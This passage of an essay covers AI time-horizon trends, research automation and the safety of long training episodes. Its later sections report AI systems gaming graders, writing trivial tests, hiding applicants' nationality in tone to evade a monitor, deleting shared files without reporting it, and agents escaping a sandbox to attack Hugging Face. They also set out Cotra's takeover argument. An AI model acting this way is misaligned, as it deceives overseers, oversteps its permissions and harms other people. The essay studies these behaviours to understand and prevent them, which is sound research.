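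METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January, enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Five of them show the trend:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
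| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |

The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. This is the kind of trend the student had found missing in 2022. It does not isolate the effect of RLHF, because the models also gained from more pretraining, automatic rewards and better software around them.

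The human times are least certain for the longest tasks, where they matter most. METR had measured them for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by a blogger called ErnestScribbler, repeated the whole calculation with such uncertainties included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a stated horizon of 40 hours could really be 17 or 92.

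A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people also adds more difficulty for AI at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Across 26 AI systems, tasks that took people two minutes were almost as hard as those that took them 30, and difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in the time horizon may have required little improvement in ability, while growth beyond half an hour has required AI to complete harder tasks.

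### The November 2026 update

By the spring of 2026 the tasks were no longer hard enough to measure the best models well. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of the set's 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a compiler, very precisely specified programs that would have taken a person weeks or months. Cotra no longer thought it plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks ten months later. In May, METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

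METR published its replacement on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The new set includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Forty hours is seven and a half times the horizon of Opus 4.5, or nearly three doublings in about a year, so the pace has held and Cotra's prediction was right.

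Such long tasks are also expensive for METR to calibrate, because each human attempt at a week-long task takes a week of a professional's time. A company that wants people to compare long attempts faces the same cost.

Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. In one, they designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it, though the bar was apparently lower than being useful to METR's own staff.

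The designer of an evaluation can't quickly test whether it measures the right thing. They find out after running it on several models, arguing about the results and perhaps watching those models in use for months. By contrast, the software tasks in METR's original set had automatic scoring.

### The five steps

Models now generate good hypotheses in fields where they can discard bad ones quickly. In mathematics, a proof checker rejects mistakes at once, and models have proved conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades. Parts of machine learning also allow quick tests. In a November summary, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the company's earlier Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, mainly because it did well at the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Success depends on having ideas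 about what would speed up training, and a model can test each idea within minutes or hours by timing a training run. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research but thought it unlikely.

Models have also become better at designing experiments, at least when the goal can be expressed as a number. Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, describes a benchmark in which a model designs experiments to find the best way to do something, such as fine-tune another model for a given task. A model with better research taste finds more informative experiments, so it reaches the same result with less computation. Scores on this benchmark began to rise faster around the start of 2026. METR's evaluation-design task is a harder version of the same step because the designer must also decide what is worth measuring.

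*TASTE* (2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton, provides the most direct evidence on how well models judge proposed experiments. It tests whether a model can pick the proposal that experts preferred in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. In August the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

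With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. The August result was therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and the apparent decline since then may be noise. But a strong upward trend should still have been visible, and none was. The human figure also shows that experts often disagree, so even a perfect judge of research could not score 100%.

How well a model chooses between hypotheses depends on how decisive the experiment was. If one change makes training 10% faster and the other makes it slower, the choice takes little judgment. When the evidence is mixed, a researcher has to weigh arguments. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tests something closer to this with its benchmark LMCA, in which models try to match the scores experts gave to more than 1,000 arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Todd reports steady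 improvement over three years and calculates that models will match human experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend since 2023 continues.

None of these tests covers the last step, judging a finished paper. The closest is another Redwood evaluation that Todd cites, in which models comment on research notes about AI alignment and people grade the comments. Todd describes similar progress there. But writing useful comments is easier than judging whether a paper's main idea will still matter in five years, and the models are too new for anyone to have checked their judgments over that long.

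Most of the remaining weakness is on short tasks. An expert can compare two research proposals or score an argument in minutes, and neither task requires a model to take a long series of actions. But models already complete checkable tasks that take people a week. The student listed both task length and poor feedback as obstacles, but by late 2026 poor feedback was clearly the larger one for these five steps.

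A whole project still combines several of these decisions. If a model chose the better of two options 60% of the time, it would get five independent decisions all right in 8% of projects, while a person who was right 77% of the time would do so in 27%. A wrong decision does less damage in real projects, because a researcher often notices it and goes back, though noticing also takes judgement.

### Research inside AI companies

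Benchmark tasks are carefully specified. AI companies have begun to publish how well their models do work that their own researchers delegate to them.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. For now, people set OpenAI's research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* adds that agents rarely did high-level planning, and that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed had needed at least one human intervention.

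In November OpenAI published a second report under the same main title, with more detail on where agents succeed. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the time on complex code for running trained models.

These figures look far worse than a horizon of a working week. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the two at an 80% success rate. METR had not measured all the models, so Naam estimated their METR horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For the same models, the estimated METR horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best models available on September 1, the estimate was 26.7 hours, or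 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These last two ratios imply that agents are 80% reliable only on internal tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

Part of the gap may arise because some of the work people give to agents is impossible, an objection that Naam answers. If 15% of it were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to succeed at 80% overall, and it could do that only on much shorter tasks. METR removes or repairs tasks that turn out to be broken, whereas a researcher with a bad idea hands it to the agent. Critics also told Naam that the index may be a poor guide to METR's horizon and that Anthropic's models may be further ahead.

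The OpenAI figures also suggest that task length is not the main difficulty. Success falls only from 80% on 12-minute tasks to 46% on tasks of about three hours, which are fifteen times as long. On METR's curve with β at 1, it would fall to 21%. The comparison is rough, because it combines figures from two accounts and researchers choose which tasks to give the agents.

Hong (2026) describes a similar shortfall in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, after Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own daily work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

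Yet agents that need supervision can speed up research a great deal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on staff interviews and internal data about training and computing. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), its main conclusion is that Anthropic's capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks that AI's contribution to the research probably explains most of the acceleration, and it found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

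The published evidence does not fully support the conclusion. It centres on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, on which progress was 1.9 times as fast as before. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence about the cause. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

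*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a smaller experiment that measured AI's effect on people's work directly. METR gave people eight hours to make a training script run faster and randomly assigned them one of two Claude models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The experiment was a pilot on one task with an exact measure of success.

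Doubling the pace of research does not require AI to do the whole loop. If AI takes over a fraction f of the work, does it instantly, and leaves people to do the rest at their old pace, research goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f)

Automating half the work is enough to double the pace. If human judgement takes up a fifth of research time, automating everything else speeds research up at most five times, however good the agents become. METR's finding is therefore compatible with AI that is still only what the student called a research assistant, but doubling the pace at a leading company is already a large effect.

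### Will hard-to-check work catch up?

Todd thinks people who point to the weak results on judgement are confusing being worse at something with not improving at it, and estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is hard to check. In Todd's view, checkability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on such tasks but take longer. On a benchmark of realistic legal work, for instance, GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. Todd expects that four more years of present trends would probably make AI superhuman at many hard-to-check tasks.

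Some of Todd's evidence is weaker than the rest. Spending on legal AI roughly tripled in 2026, and books with substantial AI-written text account for about 10% of revenue, but these figures measure use, and people will use a tool that is worse than an expert if it is cheap. The evidence from readers' preferences between short pieces of writing is also weaker, because RLHF has optimised for those preferences from the start. The benchmarks with expert judgements are better evidence, but they disagree, with Redwood's showing steady progress and *TASTE* showing none.

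Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. Their description and Todd's can both be true of the same data, although they seem to conflict. For example, the horizon for checkable work might be 40 hours and double every 3.6 months, while the horizon for hard-to-check work follows the same path two years later. Two years contain 6.7 doublings, so the second horizon would be about a hundredth of the first, or 24 minutes. A year later both would have grown tenfold, to 400 hours and four hours. The lag would still be two years, but the gap would have widened from about 40 hours to about 396.

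Naam's ratios fit this picture surprisingly well. At the same doubling time, a factor of 33 corresponds to a lag of 18 months and a factor of 133 to a lag of 25 months. The gap that Naam presents as a refutation of the forecasts could therefore be a delay of about two years. Naam's second finding is a bigger problem for Todd's view. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied, and the lag will get longer if that continues. Four months of data from one company are not enough to settle the question.

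Toby Ord, whose estimates of reinforcement learning's inefficiency came up earlier, said in June 2026 that he expected ability at hard-to-check work to plateau at a lower level. Overoptimisation could cause this, because training against an imperfect judge improves true quality only up to a point. Early results can't distinguish a plateau from a lag. Steady gains on tests such as LMCA, up to and beyond the experts' own level, would be evidence against Ord's prediction, while several generations of models stuck at the level of *TASTE* would support it.

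In June the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel added the condition that a task must be easy to repeat as well as checkable. A court's verdict shows clearly who won, but a lawyer cannot argue the same case 64 times before the same jury to find out which opening works best. Much of science has the same problem. A clinical trial gives a clear result, but it takes three years and many millions of dollars, so training that compares dozens of attempts at one problem could not use it.

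Patel has since shortened the forecast, largely because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Mathematics fully meets Patel's June condition, since a computer can check another attempt at almost no cost. The mathematics example is therefore evidence mainly about fields where attempts are cheap. AI research meets the condition only in part. A researcher can test many ideas on small models in an hour, but some of those ideas fail on larger models, and a full-sized training run may cost hundreds of millions of dollars. How far Patel's new forecast is justified depends on how much of AI research people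 can do at small scale, and on whether an AI that mastered AI research could make progress in fields with slow experiments.

### What it would cost to learn from long projects

Cotra had tried to put a price on long tasks two years before the essay that prompted the student's objection. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model. In its main approach, the computation is

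F × H × N

where F is the computation the model uses for each second of experience, which Cotra based on estimates for the human brain, and N is the number of samples it has to learn from, which grows with the size of the model. H is the horizon length, meaning how much experience it takes, on average, to find out whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. Predicting the next word has a horizon of about a second. If the only feedback on a project comes after a month, the horizon may be a month. Cotra considered horizons from one second to about 32 years. This is a different quantity from METR's time horizon, which describes what a finished model can do.

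To illustrate with round numbers, suppose a model uses 10¹⁵ operations per second of experience and needs 10¹¹ samples, and a dollar buys 10¹⁸ operations.

| Horizon length | Computation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 6 × 10²⁷ | $6 billion |
| 1 hour | 3.6 × 10²⁹ | $360 billion |
| 1 day | 8.6 × 10³⁰ | $8.6 trillion |
| 30 days | 2.6 × 10³² | $259 trillion |

The largest AI companies could pay the cost in the first row, but the cost in the last row is more than twice the world's annual economic output. If all the learning had to come from month-long projects, the student would be right in practice, even if the judges were perfect and the algorithm ran into no new difficulty.

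Nobody has trained a model that way, because models are trained on next-token prediction first. In the same example, one month-long attempt uses 2.6 × 10²¹ operations and costs about $2,600. If the model first learned from all 10¹¹ samples with a one-minute horizon and then needed only 100,000 month-long attempts, those attempts would cost $259 million and add about 4% to the total. Even 5.3 million month-long attempts, as many as DeepSeek's R1-Zero made at its much shorter problems, would cost about $14 billion.

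So the estimate depends almost entirely on how much of the required skill a model can learn only from long tasks. The experiments with arithmetic chains and Sudoku suggest that this is a small but important share. But those tasks are simple compared with research, and nobody has measured how many month-long projects a model must train on to learn good judgement about them.

### Three routes to transformative AI

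One route is to train directly on long projects. Computing costs no longer rule this out, provided that most of the skill comes from elsewhere, but the time required might, because rounds of training have to follow one another. Agents work faster than people, so an agent might finish a month of human programming in two days. At that pace, 650 rounds, as many as R1-Zero had, would take about three and a half years. Even *KLong*'s six-hour limit is far short of a month. Agents also can't speed up experiments that depend on cells growing, so this route is most plausible for software, mathematics and small machine-learning experiments.

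The second route is to train models on short, checkable tasks and rely on what they learn transferring to long, open-ended ones. The evidence is better for transfer from short tasks to long ones than from checkable tasks to open-ended ones. METR's results are encouraging on the first, since models complete tasks that take people a working week, although the longest published training episodes last hours. But an agent five times as fast as a person would finish such a task in eight hours, which is not far beyond *KLong*'s limit, and companies may have trained on longer episodes without saying so.

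It is harder to show that training on checkable tasks also improves judgement. Todd counts this transfer among the reasons to expect progress, and scores on LMCA have risen during years in which developers trained heavily on mathematics and code. But the same developers also used larger models, human ratings and written rubrics, any of which could have raised the scores. To isolate the effect, researchers could train copies of one model only on checkable tasks, for different lengths of time, and measure how well each copy judges research. If judgement stopped improving while scores on the checkable tasks kept rising, companies would need a better source of feedback for the steps the student singled out.

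The third route is for AI to help find a better way of learning. People learn to judge research from a few dozen projects in a career, so learning from rare feedback is evidently possible. A method closer to human efficiency would make the month-long horizon much less of an obstacle. Todd argues that finding such a method is probably a checkable task, and that it could happen in as little as a year. METR's findings at Anthropic make this more credible than it would have been in 2022. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors without human help, less than a year away.

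Whether the discovery can be checked depends on what the new method is supposed to do. A claim that it learns mathematics from a tenth of the data is easy to test. Testing whether it gives models better judgement about slow, uncertain research requires a trustworthy measure of that judgement, and *TASTE*, with its 92 pairs and disagreeing experts, shows how crude the present measures are. Researchers could test the method on old projects whose outcomes they know, as long as the model's training data did not mention them. A method that predicted those outcomes from the early evidence would be promising, but researchers would still have to wait to learn whether it worked on questions that were open when they ran the test.

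If this route succeeds, the student and Cotra could both claim they were right, because an AI research assistant trained with existing methods might find the breakthrough the student thought necessary.

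## What does the length of training episodes mean for safety?

People can give reliable feedback only on work they can follow, and longer work takes more effort to follow. This limits companies that want AI to run long projects, but it is also a protection, because a system rewarded only for steps people approve of has little incentive to learn plans that nobody understands. A developer who rewards only the final result gives up that protection, since training then reinforces whatever led to the result.

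Some of the people who developed RLHF were thinking about this choice between human feedback and automatic rewards. According to a reply to Cotra's 2022 essay, many safety researchers expected pure human feedback to end badly, but preferred it to training AI on fully automatic rewards and hoping the AI would become helpful as it got smarter. They wanted to move AI companies away from automatic rewards. Four years later, most of the published successes on long tasks still rely on automatic rewards.

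### Cotra's takeover argument

Cotra argued that a company training a model like Alex would probably lose control of it, given three assumptions: HFDT can produce a transformative model, the company races to make its models as powerful as possible, and it takes only basic precautions, such as testing for bad behaviour and training it away. Cotra made the second and third assumptions to show what better precautions would have to achieve, not as predictions.

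A model capable of frontier science would understand its training, including who gives the rewards and what they tend to overlook. Cotra compares it to a student who knows how a professor's politics affect the grades. In some episodes, the model could get more reward by looking good than by being honest, for example by polishing the parts of a report that evaluators check and neglecting the rest. Cotra calls this "playing the training game", and training would favour it over honesty whenever honesty got less reward.

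The damage is small while the model works in a controlled setting. Then the company deploys hundreds of thousands of copies to do research and keeps training them on the results. The copies work too fast for people to follow, so the rewards come to depend on crude signs such as rising profits. Eventually the copies could get more reward by seizing control of whatever determines it than by pleasing people. If the company catches and penalises an early attempt, the copies may learn to wait until nobody can stop them.

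Episode length matters because Alex's training maximises reward only up to the end of the current episode. If an episode is one answer, preparing for the next answer earns no reward. In a month-long episode, tampering with the evaluators' records in the first week can increase reward in the fourth, and training will then reinforce the tampering. But short episodes don't remove the whole problem. A model can still flatter evaluators in a single answer, and it might acquire a lasting goal that it pursues across many episodes.

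### Replies to the argument

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training a model with reward does not necessarily make it want reward. Cotra partly agrees in her essay, noting that evolution selected people for reproduction but produced creatures who want companionship and prestige. She argues that a model with goals of its own would still try to take over, because people could otherwise retrain it or shut it down. This argument requires the goals to be ambitious and long-lasting, since a model that cares only about finishing its current task would have much less to gain from a takeover.

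Another reply is that a model may try cheating too rarely for training to reinforce it much. Cotra argues that honesty can earn as much reward as playing the training game only if the model never finds an episode in which dishonesty earns more. But training can reinforce only what the model tries. Suppose dishonesty would earn more reward in one episode in 1,000, and the model tries it in one in 1,000 of those. In 5.3 million attempts, the number that DeepSeek's R1-Zero made, the model would be rewarded for dishonesty about five times, which is probably too few to form a habit. If it can recognise the opportunities and takes half of them, the number rises to about 2,650. The reply is therefore good for models that discover cheating only by accident, and much weaker for models that reason about how their graders work.

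Companies could also use better judges. Cotra imagines a model that answers questions from young children while older children grade its honesty, then answers the older children while teenagers grade it, and so on. The model might learn to always be honest in case a wiser judge is watching, or it might equally learn that the series of judges has to end somewhere and that it only needs to satisfy the last ones. If the fifteenth-century Church had trained Alex with its best scholars as judges, Alex would have learned to tell those scholars what they believed.

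Some researchers told Cotra that doing what people intend might be an especially simple strategy, so training would tend to find it first. Cotra thought it unwise to rely on the assumption that training would be powerful enough to produce a transformative model but too weak to find a strategy that earns more reward. Some later experiments, described below, give the researchers' hope more support than it had in 2022.

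### Training one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a precaution that does not depend on the judge noticing bad behaviour. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action with the highest value of

reward now + expected later rewards

whereas MONA trains it to choose the action with the highest value of

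reward now + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much an action will help with the rest of the task, made without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, because the overseer approves of early steps that belong to a good plan. But training never credits an earlier action with a later reward, so the agent gains nothing by preparing a trick whose purpose the overseer can't see.

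One of the test environments, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want only one box delivered, so the episode ends when a camera detects a box going into the hole. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera with a box and then delivering both.

If the honest route takes 10 steps and the cheating route takes 30, the honest route earns 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 and the cheating route earns 2 − 0.30 = 1.70, so ordinary training favours cheating. Under MONA, the step that blocks the camera incurs a penalty of 0.01, and training does not count any later benefit from it. An overseer who expects the agent to head for the hole will approve of that step less than a step towards the hole.

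The researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised in this environment. Looking further ahead made cheating more likely. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent had to look somewhat further ahead to do the task at all, but even with large errors they found a setting where it did well without cheating. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the difference between MONA and ordinary training using the published code.

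### Easy tests and hidden nationalities

The other two environments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and had two steps each. In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model judged whether the tests were correct, but nobody rewarded the tests for covering the whole problem. (The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer, since it was otherwise too good for training to improve it much.)

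With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same answer, which made them trivial to pass. Its reward rose, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, the model earned less reward but wrote better programs.

In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers biased the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

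The model with ordinary training hardly ever triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's decisions changed. One applicant had an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. The rewritten application presented these figures as a strength when the applicant was Welsh, but warned that they left very little disposable income when the applicant was English. The model had learned to signal the nationality through tone. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

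Long-running agents such as Cursor's Composer 2 have a similar structure, because the final reward also trains the agent's summaries of its earlier work. Nobody has reported hidden information in those summaries, and Cursor's reward gives the model no obvious reason to hide any. But the loan experiment suggests that if a developer penalised summary content that helped the model succeed, the final reward could train the model to disguise that content.

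### What MONA costs and where it fails

MONA did not reduce real quality in the programming task, and in the loan task it lost only the accuracy that came from forbidden information. The tests favoured MONA because the researchers designed both environments so that the extra reward from ordinary training was illegitimate. MONA would be at a disadvantage when an excellent plan looks strange. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that top players first took for a blunder. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned that move.

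How much this matters for useful work is unknown. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, an interview with one of MONA's developers, Filan suggests training a Go program on the approval of a strong amateur and measuring how far it surpasses the amateur. Lindner likes the idea. He expects myopic training to produce significantly superhuman systems, because people can recognise good work that they couldn't have produced. He gives the example of research proposals, which he says are much easier to judge than to write. The *TASTE* results are a reason for caution about this example, because people often disagreed about which proposal was better.

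Lindner also says that RLHF as developers usually practise it is "kind of MONA already", because it optimises one response at a time. So the limit the student saw in RLHF is much the same as the protection MONA is meant to extend to agents. To train a research agent this way, Lindner would let it work for perhaps an hour instead of a day, and then ask whether its approach was good. Ideally, each step would be as long as possible without giving the agent time to do catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people could not undo.

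MONA offers no protection against tricks that fit within a single step. A chatbot can still flatter its user, and the programming agent could write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people can detect such tricks more easily than ones spread over many steps. This is plausible when a step is a few lines of code, but less so when it is an hour of work by an agent much faster than its overseer.

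The approval also has to come from the overseer's foresight, not from results. In another loan experiment, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the outcome as approval for the rewritten application. The model again learned to signal nationality through its tone, this time to influence the frozen copy's decision.

MONA therefore conflicts with the hindsight training that improved Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbot. Rating an agent after seeing the consequences can also reward a long scheme that appears to end well. Farquhar and colleagues think foresight, combined with other help for the judges, will be safer for superhuman systems. Hindsight seems the better choice for a shopping assistant, whose possible schemes are few and easy to inspect.

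Filan raises a harder case, adapted from an essay by the researcher Richard Ngo. An overseer might foresee that a plan will succeed without foreseeing how. Suppose an agent proposes an unusual company structure that will be profitable because it makes fraud easy. An overseer who predicts the profits but misses the fraud will approve, and MONA will reinforce the proposal. Lindner accepts that this can happen, particularly if the overseer relies on a prediction market, where some traders may see that the plan will score well without saying why. But Lindner thinks that people who can't see how a plan works usually won't predict its success either, so they won't approve it.

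MONA also removes only the incentive that comes from training on later rewards. A model that acquired a goal in another way, such as from its pretraining text, can still make long plans to pursue it. MONA therefore answers the part of Cotra's argument about learning to maximise reward better than the part about goals that arise by accident. Nobody has shown MONA working on a realistic task. Lindner says the team began with more ambitious environments, but the agents of the time were too weak to train in them. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for 2025 systems.

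### How often do agents cheat?

The best comparison across companies is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It covers 20 models and measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

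| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The exact figures are uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. But a difference between 1% and 60% is far too large to be due to chance, so training capable agents does not inevitably lead to frequent cheating.

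Even a low rate of cheating can add up over a long project. If an agent cheats on 0.8% of tasks, it has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in a project of 100 such tasks, assuming each task is independent. At 4.1% per task, the chance is 98%.

Cheating rates also depend heavily on the situation. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at early versions of one set of tasks, often by trying to steal the grading rubric. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a language model to look for cheating in records of agents' actions, and treats its figures as lower bounds because that model may miss some cases.

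*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how circumstances affect cheating, using 20,111 agents. When agents learned that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Among agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. Seeing a cheat still influenced agents when an AI reviewer had rejected it, and 34% of them cheated. A long project with a shared record gives agents more chances to see an earlier cheat, so length could increase cheating even if training had nothing to do with it.

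### Is there a link to episode length?

No published study appears to have trained the same language model on short and on long episodes and then compared how often it cheats. Gray Swan's results can't provide this comparison, because the models differ in many ways and their developers do not publish the lengths of their training episodes.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) comes closer by chaining tasks together as a stand-in for longer work, with opportunities to skip checks or tamper with the grading code. But it varies the length of the test for 13 already trained models, so it can show whether an agent cheats more on longer work, but not whether long training episodes taught it to.

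Camera Dropbox is the only experiment described here in which a longer training horizon caused more cheating with everything else held constant, but its environment is only a grid with two boxes. The loan and programming experiments show that the same thing can happen in a language model over two steps. Longer episodes probably allow more elaborate cheating because they contain more ways to influence the final reward, but how much more often models would learn to use them is unknown.

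An incident in July 2026 shows that agents can already cheat through long, coordinated plans. According to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Agents escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This closely fits the description of a multi-step reward hack, but it doesn't show whether the agents learned the behaviour from long episodes, short ones or text about hacking.

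### Does good behaviour carry over to long work?

Companies do much of their training in good conduct through short exchanges, then ask the model to work alone for hours. Whether the good conduct carries over to long tasks depends on what the model learned. A model that learned that honesty matters should be about as honest on long tasks as on short ones, but if it learned only how an honest chatbot answer sounds, the training may have no effect on its five-hundredth command in a programming session.

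*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026) reports encouraging evidence from Anthropic, where older Claude models were trained to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Although giving advice is quite different from acting, this training reduced a model's own misbehaviour to about zero on a test made of fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

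Jack Lindsey (2026), from the same company, gives a less favourable view in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also saw narrow learning when they trained on cases like the test, and their better methods taught reasons that could apply elsewhere. Their success is still limited evidence about long tasks, because a fictional dilemma presents the model with an explicit ethical choice. In a long project, the choice may be hard to notice and may come after hours of work towards a goal the model could not reach if it reported honestly.

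Bad behaviour can carry over as well. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that models that learn to cheat on low-stakes tasks also cheat when the stakes are high. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 32% after seeing an empty record. If a company teaches a model good conduct and then rewards it for the results of long tasks, loopholes in how those results are checked may weaken the good conduct. To test this, researchers could give two copies of a model the same ethical training, reward one for short tasks and the other for long ones, and measure how both behave on projects of increasing length.

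### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, whose 2017 experiments taught systems to play Atari games from human judgements, thinks the danger is close. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). The worry is that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that the models are learning to game the grading. Cotra described much the same mechanism in 2022.

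People who doubt the forecast can accept that models game their graders. Developers have found ways to reduce this behaviour, as the difference between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 suggests, and the July attack became public within the month. Gaming a grader is also far easier than taking control of a society. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who expect AI to be transformative, argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what it can do. On that view, institutions will hand over control slowly and can use the time to become more resilient. Three years would be very little time for AI to gain the access that a takeover requires.

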